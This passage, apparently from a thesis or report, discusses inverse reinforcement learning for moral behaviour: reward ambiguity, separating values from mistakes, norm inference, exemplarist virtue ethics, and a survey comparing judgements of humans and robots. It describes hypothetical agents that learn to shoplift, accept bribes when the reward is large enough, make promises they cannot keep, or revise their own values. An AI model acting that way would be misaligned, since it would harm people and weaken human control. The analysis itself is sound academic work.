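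| Choice | (0, 1, 0), three strangers | (1, 0.7, 0), three strangers | (0, 1, 0), six strangers | (1, 0.7, 0), six strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the strangers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Return as promised | 1 | 1.03 | 1 | 1.03 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with weights (0, 1, 0) still keeps the promise, but the agent with weights (1, 0.7, 0) breaks it. More recordings of the original fire would not show which agent is right.

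Clara, who varies her choices, leaves the same kind of gap. Maximum-entropy IRL gave her weights of (2.64, 2.68, 0), with the third set to zero by convention. Weights of (1.64, 2.01, −1) fit her hundred fires just as well, and so does every set of the form

(2.64 + c, 2.68 + 2c/3, c)

for any number c. In the original fire, c adds the same amount to the reward for all three choices, so the percentages stay the same. With six strangers, it adds 2c to the reward for saving them and only c to the others. Among the fires in which the agent rescues somebody, it then saves the six strangers about 85 per cent of the time if c is 0 and 67 per cent if c is −1. With c at −2.64, which gives the earlier weights of (0, 0.92, −2.64), the figure is 29 per cent.

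### What behaviour can identify

Ng and Russell described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). When the reward depends only on the state, the condition, which Oh derives in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is

Σ P(s′|s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

for every state s and every action a. Here a₁ is the demonstrator's action, P gives the chance of each next state s′, and V is the value of a state under the demonstrator's policy. In other words, the demonstrator's action must lead, on average, to states at least as good as any other action would. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition for any behaviour, because every state is then worth the same.

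Martin's *Lecture6 IRL* describes one way to exclude such degenerate answers, which is to choose the reward function that gives the demonstrator's action the largest lead over the second-best action. If each weight must be between 0 and 1, this rule gives (0, 1, 0) for the person who always keeps the promise, because any positive weight on saving people would shrink the lead of returning over saving three strangers. If the weights can go down to −1, the rule gives (−1, 1, −1), which penalises saving people. The rule removes the ambiguity, but it does not tend to find the demonstrator's values.

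Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward function that fits a demonstrator whose choices follow the exponential formula, as Clara's do. For any policy π and any function v, the reward function

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly that policy. Here λ sets how random the choices are, T gives the chances of moving between states, and v(s) is the value of being in state s. The policy puts no restriction on v. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n numbers free. Clara chooses among three actions in a single state, so one number is free, and it corresponds to c.

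In longer problems, different rewards can explain the same choice because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for the later rewards it makes possible. Suppose a robot can make a promise and later keep or break it, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Reward function | Making a promise | Keeping it | Breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |

Under both functions, making and keeping a promise is worth 0.9, while making and breaking one is worth 0, the same as never promising. A and B therefore produce the same behaviour, although A rewards keeping promises and B rewards making them and punishes breaking them. Applying potential shaping to A gives B. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward for some function Φ of the state. Here Φ is 1 while a promise is outstanding and 0 otherwise.

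The difference matters if the designer gives the robot function B but sets γ to 0.5. A promise the robot knows it cannot keep is then worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the robot makes it. Under function A, such a promise is still worth 0.

Cao and colleagues proved that if the same reward function explains behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, that behaviour can determine the reward function except for a constant added to every reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the two environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to explain why two environments may not be enough. The reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first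 environment changes it in the same way as shaping it with another potential in the second.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. If the reward stays the same over time and the observer knows the reward for the final state, the observer can identify the rest of the reward, up to a constant, from how a person's choices change as time runs out. Cao and colleagues also require that the person could reach every state by the deadline and that the possible routes are varied enough. The observer has to see many episodes, not one long one.

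In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) considered rewards that can also depend on how an action turns out. This adds another ambiguity, because moving reward between an action's possible outcomes doesn't change behaviour if the average stays the same. For example, Ben heads for the far roof when the chance of getting through is one half. He might value a successful trip at 3 points and a failed one at 0, or success at 1 point and failure at 2. Both average 1.5, which beats 1 point for the near roof. If the chance falls to three in ten, the far roof averages 0.9 under the first reward function, so Ben would choose the near roof. Under the second, which values failure above success, it averages 1.7, so he would still choose the far roof.

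Skalse and colleagues proved that, in general, this problem can be arbitrarily large. When a new environment changes the probabilities of some actions' outcomes, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits all the original behaviour and gives those actions that average in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on outcomes, and the problem disappears if they depend only on the state and action. In the flood example, a designer could also avoid it by rewarding only the number of people saved. Potential shaping is harder to remove when rewards depend on outcomes, because it leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor.

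Ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in use. For example, a robot that will only face the original fire can use any reward function with the same best actions as the demonstrator's. Skalse and colleagues call the amount of ambiguity an application can accept its ambiguity tolerance. This tolerance is high for reproducing a recorded choice but low for extending the choice to new cases, which was the main reason to prefer IRL to cloning.

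### Separating values from mistakes

These theorems assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator's values lead to actions. Suppose the record of Clara's actions in the hundred fires is the same, but smoke hid the strangers' door in fifty of them, and she returned to the one person in all fifty. In the other fifty, she saved the strangers 28 times, returned 20 times and left twice. Fitting only the fires where she could see the door gives weights of (2.64, 1.42, 0), under which she now prefers saving the strangers.

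*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and errors. The observer knows only the policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it. Any reward function can be paired with any policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward, so observation alone can't rule out any reward function.

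The table shows four explanations of why a person returns as promised in the original fire. For each, it shows what a robot would do in the same fire if it adopted the person's reward function and maximised it competently.

| Reward function | Planner | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Takes the best action | Returns as promised |
| Weights (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | Takes the worst action | Leaves at once |
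| Zero for everything | Returns whatever the reward | Has no preference |
| 1 for returning, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Returns as promised |

Watching the person in other fires does not help to separate the first two explanations, because maximising a reward and minimising its negative always give the same action. This ambiguity is worse than the one between functions A and B, which a change of discount factor can resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result to show that, whatever policy a robot follows, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

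Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program can also produce the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Explanations that only restate the behaviour are about as short as that, so they are among the simplest. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so an explanation with the person's values and one with their exact opposite are about equally simple.

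These results hold for any computer language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that a reasonable account of a person is much longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to describe each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also include judgements about rationality on which people disagree. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

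This argument does not undermine scientists' use of simplicity to find laws of nature, even though a record of physical events also has degenerate explanations, such as a "law" that lists everything that happened. A physicist who wants only predictions can accept any explanation that makes the right ones, but a robot that has to act on someone's values must separate those values correctly from the person's mistakes, because it will keep the values and try to avoid the mistakes.

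People often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's point that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. An IRL system needs such assumptions too, even if its designer never states them. The exponential formula is one of them, because it treats Clara's less common choices as random variation and not as a sign of smoke.

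### Duties that depend on the past

Even with perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's reasoning, IRL can fail because no reward function of the permitted kind fits the demonstrations, as in the earlier example where the state omits the tenant's past rent payment. Kasenberg and colleagues tested this with a simulated care robot that should look after a patient only while the patient consents.

At each step, the patient gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The state records the current signal and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, but no earlier signals. The robot's norm, written in temporal logic, is that after consent it must give care until the patient withdraws consent, and after withdrawal it must not give care until the patient consents again.

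In each of 500 trials, a program that followed this norm gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. The researchers ran IRL on them with one feature for each of the six possible states, then tested the learned policy for another 30 runs of 30 steps. In every trial, the policy took the wrong action in 30 to 70 per cent of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care the patient wanted.

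Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this to missing memory, but the robot's last action can serve as the memory. A robot that starts when the patient consents, stops when the patient withdraws consent, and otherwise repeats its last action will follow the norm perfectly. This rule uses only the recorded state, so a behavioural clone could have learned it, as could an IRL method that rewards combinations of states and actions.

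The failure seems to come instead from a reward that depended only on the state. The next signal is random, so the robot's action affects only whether the next state records care. With such a reward, the same action is better in every state, so the best policy either always gives care or never does, unless the two actions tie. Either policy would be wrong about half the time, which is consistent with the reported range.

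The missing memory would become an obstacle if the task changed slightly, so that the robot sometimes had to interrupt care to fetch medicine. Its last action would then no longer show whether the patient had consented, and no reward based on the recorded state and the next action could distinguish when it should resume care from when it should not.

The usual solution is to enlarge the state. Recording the latest instruction would only double the states from six to twelve. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that designers do not know in advance which past events an unfamiliar norm will involve, and that knowing this is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". That claim seems too strong, since a designer can decide to record consent and promises without knowing how much weight a demonstrator gives them. But a designer can't choose to record events that nobody thought of, and recording everything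 is impractical because thirty steps with three possible signals each already give about 200 trillion histories.

Their alternative, norm inference, searches for a logical statement that the demonstrator seems to follow. For each candidate, the program builds a small automaton that records only the part of the past that the statement refers to, and adds this record to the state. The search favours short statements that the demonstrations satisfy much better than random behaviour would. The designer doesn't have to specify what to remember but, as Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge, still has to supply the basic facts from which the statements are built, such as "consent given".

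The researchers did not run norm inference on the consent task, because finding such a complex norm would take a long time. The experiment therefore shows that one version of IRL failed, but it doesn't show whether norm inference would have succeeded. They tested norm inference separately, on demonstrators who had no norms. In each of 50 trials on a four-by-four grid, every cell had a random reward, and each move went in an unintended direction a fifth of the time. The agents that followed the inferred norms often earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrators. The researchers did not run IRL on this task, so neither experiment compares the two methods directly.

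### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to resolve the ambiguity is to record the same person in several dilemmas. If a demonstrator keeps the promise with three strangers in the building but breaks it with four, and doesn't mind damage to the robot, the weight on the promise must be between 2/3 and 1 times the weight on people. This range is enough to predict the choice between the two rescues for any number of strangers.

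With Clara, a second dilemma can determine c. The logarithm of how many times more often she saves n strangers than returns is

(n/3)(2.64 + c) − (3.56 + c)

With six strangers, this is 1.72 + c. If she saves the six in three quarters of the fires in which she rescues somebody, c is −0.62 and her weights are (2.02, 2.26, −0.62). With four strangers, the coefficient of c is only a third as large, so the same error in the estimated logarithm produces three times the error in c. Cao and colleagues similarly warn that two environments that differ only slightly can identify the reward in theory but not from a realistic amount of data.

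The calculation also depends on the features that connect the two fires. Without them, the fires would be separate states, and the reward for each could be set independently. The calculation assumes that Clara values the sixth stranger as much as the first, and that no new consideration arises when more lives are at stake. A third or fourth kind of fire could test these assumptions, but each would require more recordings.

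Changing the environment can test assumptions about outcomes. If Ben turns to the near roof when the channel becomes more dangerous, he probably does not value failed trips. The test works only if he has the same values on both occasions and knows that the danger has changed. It also can't distinguish an unusual value from an equally unusual way of reasoning, because he would reason that way in every environment.

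Another remedy is to ask the demonstrator to compare courses of action. Skalse and colleagues showed that unlimited comparisons, including of short parts of an episode, can identify the reward for everything that could happen, leaving not even a constant unknown. This requires people's errors to follow the exponential formula exactly. How often people err then shows how close two options are in value, whereas answers without errors would show only which is better. In practice, few people would answer the same grave question often enough for their error rate to be measured, and many would repeat their first answer.

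Asking people what they value does not avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an answer is also behaviour. Someone who always acted against their own values could also misreport them. Asking helps because the designer assumes that people usually mean what they say, which is plausible but is itself a normative assumption. Even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values.

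The designer can instead state an assumption about how demonstrators make mistakes. Some of these assumptions are easy to check. A camera could show whether smoke hid the door, and a test could show whether Clara notices doors in smoke. But the assumption that she panicked when she left, and would not want a robot to do the same, is partly a judgement about what she values.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, assumed that demonstrators are still learning. In their simplest example, two actions each lead to an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who already knows this reveals nothing about their preferred fruit by choosing either action. Someone who is still learning tends to repeat an action that produced the preferred fruit and to switch after the other one, which reveals the preference. In another simulation, potential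 shaping meant that an observer could not use an experienced demonstrator's behaviour to tell four reward functions apart. After 500 recorded episodes from a learner whose choices were not too random, the observer was almost certain which function was correct.

The gain depends on correctly assuming whether the demonstrator is learning or experienced. In a grid with 25 possible reward functions, the observer initially gave the correct one a probability of 4 per cent. After 181 episodes, an observer who mistook a learner for an experienced demonstrator, or the reverse, still gave it barely more than 4 per cent. Observers who knew that the demonstrator was learning but were wrong about a detail of the learning method usually did much better, so the assumption did not have to be exact. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies mistaken assumptions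 and reward ambiguity together.

Giles and Chan also found that mistakenly treating a learner as experienced did the most damage in the earliest episodes. They see this as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording begins. Rehearsing a moral dilemma has a drawback, though, because someone who has repeatedly seen the results of breaking a promise may come to value promises differently.

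## Whose choices an agent should learn

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm was about as good at imitating a driver who aimed at other cars as it was at imitating a considerate one. In inverse reinforcement learning, whoever chooses the demonstrators therefore sets the moral standard, even if nobody writes down a rule.

Arnold and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that has 50 dollars and finds a trinket in a shop. The trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent, which can buy it, or steal it and risk a punishment of 100 points. Ignoring a small penalty for time, buying earns 60 − 30 = 30 points. Stealing earns 60 − 100p on average, where p is the chance of getting caught, so it scores higher whenever p is below 30 per cent. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent will then steal. An IRL agent that learns from its behaviour will learn to shoplift, since nothing in the record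 of that behaviour would mark the theft as wrong. Arnold and colleagues argue this from the set-up and report no experiment.

### Pointing to admirable people

Exemplarism lets us choose demonstrators without first defining the virtues. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski developed the theory in works from 2010 and 2017, and Mabaso explains it through Saul Kripke's account of how words refer to things. People could talk about water and gold long before they knew what either was made of, because they could point to samples. Chemists later found out what the samples had in common. Zagzebski treats moral terms the same way. A good person is someone like the people we point to as exemplars, and we learn what the virtues are by studying those people.

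People pick out exemplars through admiration. They refine this emotion by noticing whom others admire and by learning more about their own heroes. They can then revise a first impression and, on reflection, drop an exemplar who turns out to be a fraud.

This suits IRL well. A designer who can't define honesty may still be able to name ten honest people and record what they do.

### A formal version for machines

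Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, turned Zagzebski's theory into definitions that a program can apply. They used formal logic instead of IRL. Each state of the world has a utility μ at each time, and the total utility of an action at time t is

ν = Σ [μ(states the action starts) − μ(states the action ends)]

where the sum runs over every time step after t up to some horizon. Suppose a seller tells a customer that a kettle is second-hand. This starts the state "the customer knows the kettle's condition", worth 2 per step, and ends the state "the customer wants the kettle", worth 1 per step. Over three steps, the total is 3 × (2 − 1) = 3.

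The other definitions build on this number:

- A learner admires another agent's action if the learner is pleased and believes that the action's total utility is positive.
- An exemplar, for a given learner, is an agent whose actions the learner has admired at least n times.
- A trait is a type of action that an agent performs in a type of situation, as shown by at least m cases.
- A learner adopts a trait if it believes that one of its exemplars has it.
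- A virtuous agent is an exemplar for at least n others, and a virtue is a trait that at least n virtuous agents share.

The program finds traits by generalising. If an exemplar tells Jack and Jill the truth, the learner concludes that it should tell everyone the truth. This takes only a few observations, far fewer than Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires. But generalising can go too far. If a demonstrator keeps the promise when there are two or three strangers in the building but breaks it when there are four, an agent that generalised from the first two cases would keep it for any number.

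In a small simulation, an agent observed a market seller correctly report that one item was new and another old, then answered truthfully about a third item. The researchers had told the agent that the seller was an exemplar, so they tested how it learns a trait but not how it chooses an exemplar. The agent also learned a trait weaker than honesty, which was to state what it believes when doing so has positive utility. This leaves open what it should do when telling the truth has negative utility.

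The definitions also let a learner adopt any trait of an exemplar, including ones that nobody admires. A seller who is admired for being honest but is also rude to poor customers would pass on both habits.

A more serious problem is that Govindarajulu and colleagues leave the source of the utilities for future work. If the customer's interest in the kettle were worth 3 per step instead of 1, the seller's honesty would score −3 and no learner would admire it. Somebody must therefore decide how much honesty matters before the program can find an honest exemplar, whereas Zagzebski starts by identifying exemplars. Govindarajulu and colleagues doubt that an earlier formal theory of virtue differs from consequentialism, because it starts from good and bad states of affairs. The same doubt applies to their own definition of admiration, since it depends on utilities chosen in advance.

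### Mabaso's case for exemplarist robots

In the thesis, Mabaso aims for a robot whose behaviour meets a community's moral expectations, and doesn't claim that robots can be moral in the way people are. Other kinds of virtue ethics would require engineers to program courage or good motives, and nobody knows how to do that. Learning from examples is difficult too, but engineers already have methods for it. A robot that learns from people the community admires is also more likely to act in ways the community accepts.

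Mabaso also argues that such a robot would be a better moral agent than one that follows rules or maximises a fixed utility. Rules and utilities come from outside the robot, which can only apply them. A robot that develops its own character could revise its values, which Mabaso counts as a form of autonomy. A standard IRL agent does not fully fit this description, because it treats its reward function as fixed once training ends. Many people would object to a rescue robot that changed its values by itself. Mabaso acknowledges that people may want machines they can control, but takes no side.

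Since Robo-teacher can't feel admiration, Mabaso imagines a database that scores teachers on how well they handle morally difficult situations, perhaps using feedback from teachers, pupils and parents. The robot would learn from the teachers with the best scores. Whoever designs the score decides what counts as good teaching. In Mabaso's scenario, a parent demands that the school expel the disruptive pupil or have the robot handle her better. Such a parent might give top marks to a teacher who sends her out of the room.

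### When people admire the wrong person

Mabaso discusses two critics of exemplarism. Szutta argues that people need some idea of virtue before they can choose exemplars, because otherwise they couldn't tell an admirable person from a corrupt one. Kotsonis argues that culture shapes whom people admire, and gives the example of Nazi Germany, where propaganda influenced that choice. A robot that learned from that society's popular heroes would have learned terrible things, and polling more people to identify the heroes would not have helped.

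Zagzebski replies to the first objection that definitions do no better. Almost nobody fits a strict definition of a wise person, yet people recognise wisdom when they meet it. She replies to the second that people can correct their admiration over time. That is plausible where they can hear criticism of their heroes, but much less so under a dictatorship. Mabaso accepts this limit and concludes that exemplarist robots are suitable only for places where people enjoy ordinary freedoms and no single ideology dominates. But somebody has to judge which societies qualify, and can't do so just by asking whom their members admire.

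The comparison with gold also fails here. A chemist can correct people who mistake pyrite for gold, using a test that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings about the sample. The theory's only way to identify a false hero is further reflection by people who already admire the wrong person.

Cultures can also differ in their values without any of them being corrupt. Ghasemi and Crowley ask researchers to state which values a test assumes, rather than look for exemplars whom everyone would admire. They also suggest drawing on more traditions, such as Confucian ideas about the duties of social roles and the Daoist preference for minimal intervention. Their approach makes the choice of standard visible but doesn't determine which one a robot should follow when it serves people from several cultures.

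Even within one culture, people may admire both the saver and the promise keeper. If the robot learns from many exemplars, as Mabaso recommends, the designer again has to combine demonstrations from people who disagree.

### Few records, and from other circumstances

Records of exemplars are scarce, and the old ones that Berberich and Diepold considered describe a very different world. Mabaso suggests limiting the task. A healthcare robot could start by learning from admired healthcare workers selected by its designers. The designers could also ask exemplars what they would do in a list of situations, and let the robot improve on these answers later. Mabaso compares this to parents who choose a safe environment for their child at first and gradually allow more freedom.

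This makes the data easier to collect, but it relies on whom the designers admire instead of whom the community admires. Written answers also show how people think they would act, which may be better than how they do act. Records made in ordinary conditions will not always apply to emergencies. Mabaso rules out using exemplarist robots in war or famine because exemplars would probably behave differently there. The same worry applies to the burning building if the only records show admired firefighters on quiet days.

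### Good conduct and good reasons

Another objection is that a record of what somebody did is not evidence that it was right. An exemplarist can reply that we define "good" by pointing to exemplars, so their conduct isn't evidence about some separate standard of goodness. This reply is more convincing for a person's character as a whole than for each act. Zagzebski allows that people can misjudge an exemplar, and even a well-chosen one makes mistakes. Standard IRL gives an act that the exemplar later regretted the same weight as any other.

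Arnold and colleagues propose adding explicit norms to IRL. Their agent finds the actions that best satisfy the norms, then chooses the one with the highest reward. In the shop, a norm against leaving with unpaid goods would prevent the theft whatever the demonstrators had done. The designer must anticipate each fault and write rules, which IRL was supposed to avoid. Still, a short list of prohibitions is much easier to write than a complete moral code.

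Arnold and colleagues also object that an IRL agent may learn what to do without learning why. For example, one person who calls a nurse for a patient in pain and another who holds the patient's hand may be following the same norm. A robot that has learned only to call the nurse has no basis for trying anything else when the nurse is away, and can't explain its action to the patient. The norm inference that Kasenberg and colleagues tested would at least give the robot a stated norm it could cite, though the demonstrator may have acted for a different reason.

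*Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* (Groff and Symons, 2023) goes further, arguing that an artificial system can't be virtuous in Aristotle's sense because practical wisdom, as he understood it, is neither following rules nor generalising from cases. A policy learned through IRL is both a rule and a generalisation, so if the argument is right, a robot could make every choice a wise person would and still lack practical wisdom.

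Berberich and Diepold, who saw Aristotle's ethics as a natural fit for machine learning, set aside whether a machine can have true morality. They call a machine moral in a functional sense if people who deal with it can't distinguish its conduct from a moral human's. That is probably enough for someone who only wants a reliable robot, but reasons can affect reliability too. Someone who keeps promises for fear of blame behaves like someone who keeps them out of loyalty, but only while others are watching.

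### The runaway mine train

If we train a machine to copy an admirable person, we assume that it should do what a good person would do in its place. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether people judge humans and machines the same way. They recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly matched to the population by sex, age and ethnicity. Each participant read about four miners on a runaway train that will hit a wall and kill them. Switching the train to a side rail will save them but kill another miner.

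Each participant read one of four versions. A repairman stands at the switch in the first version and an advanced robot in the second. The third adds that the company's engineers programmed the robot. The fourth also has the robot at the switch, but participants judged the engineers who programmed it. Participants were asked whether it was permissible to divert the train (or program the robot to do so) and whether the repairman, robot or engineers should do it.

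| Who participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, described as programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The four groups differed significantly on both questions (p = 0.034 and p = 0.006), but participants judged the repairman and the first robot about equally. The clearest difference, 13.4 percentage points on the second question, was between that robot and the engineers (p = 0.001). The evidence for differences from the repairman is weaker. Fewer participants thought it permissible for the programmed robot to divert the train than for the repairman (p = 0.027), and the difference between the engineers and the repairman was borderline (p = 0.050). Neither the programmed robot nor the engineers differed significantly from the repairman on what each should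 do.

Chen and Xie distinguish three standards for a machine: how a person should act, how a machine should act, and how a designer should program a machine to act. At best, IRL from human demonstrators follows the first. If people judge how a machine is programmed more strictly than how a person acts, a robot could copy an admired repairman perfectly and still do something many people think its designers should not have taught it.

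Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. The first is that the repairman makes one decision in a terrible situation, whereas the engineers turn it into a policy for every future case. IRL also turns a single choice into a rule, even though the demonstrator may have regarded that choice as an exception. The second explanation is that people object to a machine making such a decision at all. In written comments on the programmed robot, 12.4 per cent of participants raised objections of this kind, which choosing a better exemplar would not address.

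Eighty-nine participants, about 9 per cent, said that the train should be diverted even though diverting it was impermissible. If one of them pulled the lever in a demonstration, the recording would show the choice but not the belief that it was impermissible.

Most participants in every group favoured diverting the train, so a robot that followed the majority would divert it under all three standards. The experiment therefore doesn't show that robots should act differently from people. The standards would matter more in a dilemma where opinion was evenly split. Participants judged a written story, so the study measured what people approve of rather than what they would do. The story didn't specify whether the engineers had written rules or trained the robot on data, and Chen and Xie think people might judge trained behaviour less strictly. Chen and Xie didn't ask about a robot that had learned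 from an exemplar.

### Exemplars or average people

A designer can avoid deciding who is admirable by having the agent learn from a whole group, as in the cooking-game study. Ordinary people are easier to find and record than admirable ones, and the group can at least recognise the agent's behaviour as its own. Noothigattu and colleagues showed that pooling people's records works well if the people are like-minded.

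But pooling does not correct faults that most people share. Suppose eight out of ten officials take bribes. An agent that learns from all ten will usually or always take the bribe. An exemplarist would choose the two honest officials as models, but an algorithm that averages treats them as outliers.

Choosing exemplary people is also different from choosing exemplary acts. One reference agent in the cooking-game study learned only from the moments when participants gave an onion away, though a generous person need not do that every time. A full record of the most generous players would include the times they kept an onion, so an agent could also learn when a generous person puts their own soup first.

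### Learning stable traits

Ghasemi and Crowley also want agents to learn from role models, but they want the agent to acquire traits, which they define as habits that last when the rewards, partners or surroundings change. The agent would watch which situations its role models seek or avoid and how they handle conflicts, even if their goals differ from its own. Other agents could later learn the same habits from it. To test a trait, researchers would reverse the incentives or replace the agent's partners and measure how much of the behaviour persisted. They could then distinguish promise-keeping out of loyalty from promise-keeping out of fear, which they could not do with any number of recordings made under the same conditions.

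They offer this as a research plan and report no experiments. One component is an existing method that trains the agent to maximise

E[R] − λL

Here R is the task reward, and L is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of a virtuous template. The designer chooses λ, which sets how strongly the template influences the agent. Ghasemi and Crowley report that in a simple game based on *Papers, Please*, a larger λ brought the agent closer to the template.

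A large enough reward can override such a trait. Suppose an immigration officer's template always refuses bribes, and a bribe is worth b points. If the agent accepts with probability q, its expected reward is bq and L is q², so the best q is b/(2λ), up to a maximum of 1. With λ at 5, the agent accepts a 1-point bribe 10 per cent of the time, a 2-point bribe 20 per cent of the time, and a bribe of 10 points or more every time. A larger λ raises this threshold, which is 2λ points, but no finite λ removes it.

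Ghasemi and Crowley would also put a filter of absolute prohibitions in front of the learned policies. This could stop the officer from taking any bribe, but the officer would then refuse because of the prohibition rather than the trait. They leave open whether a reinforcement-learning agent can have virtues without ultimately reducing them to a single reward.
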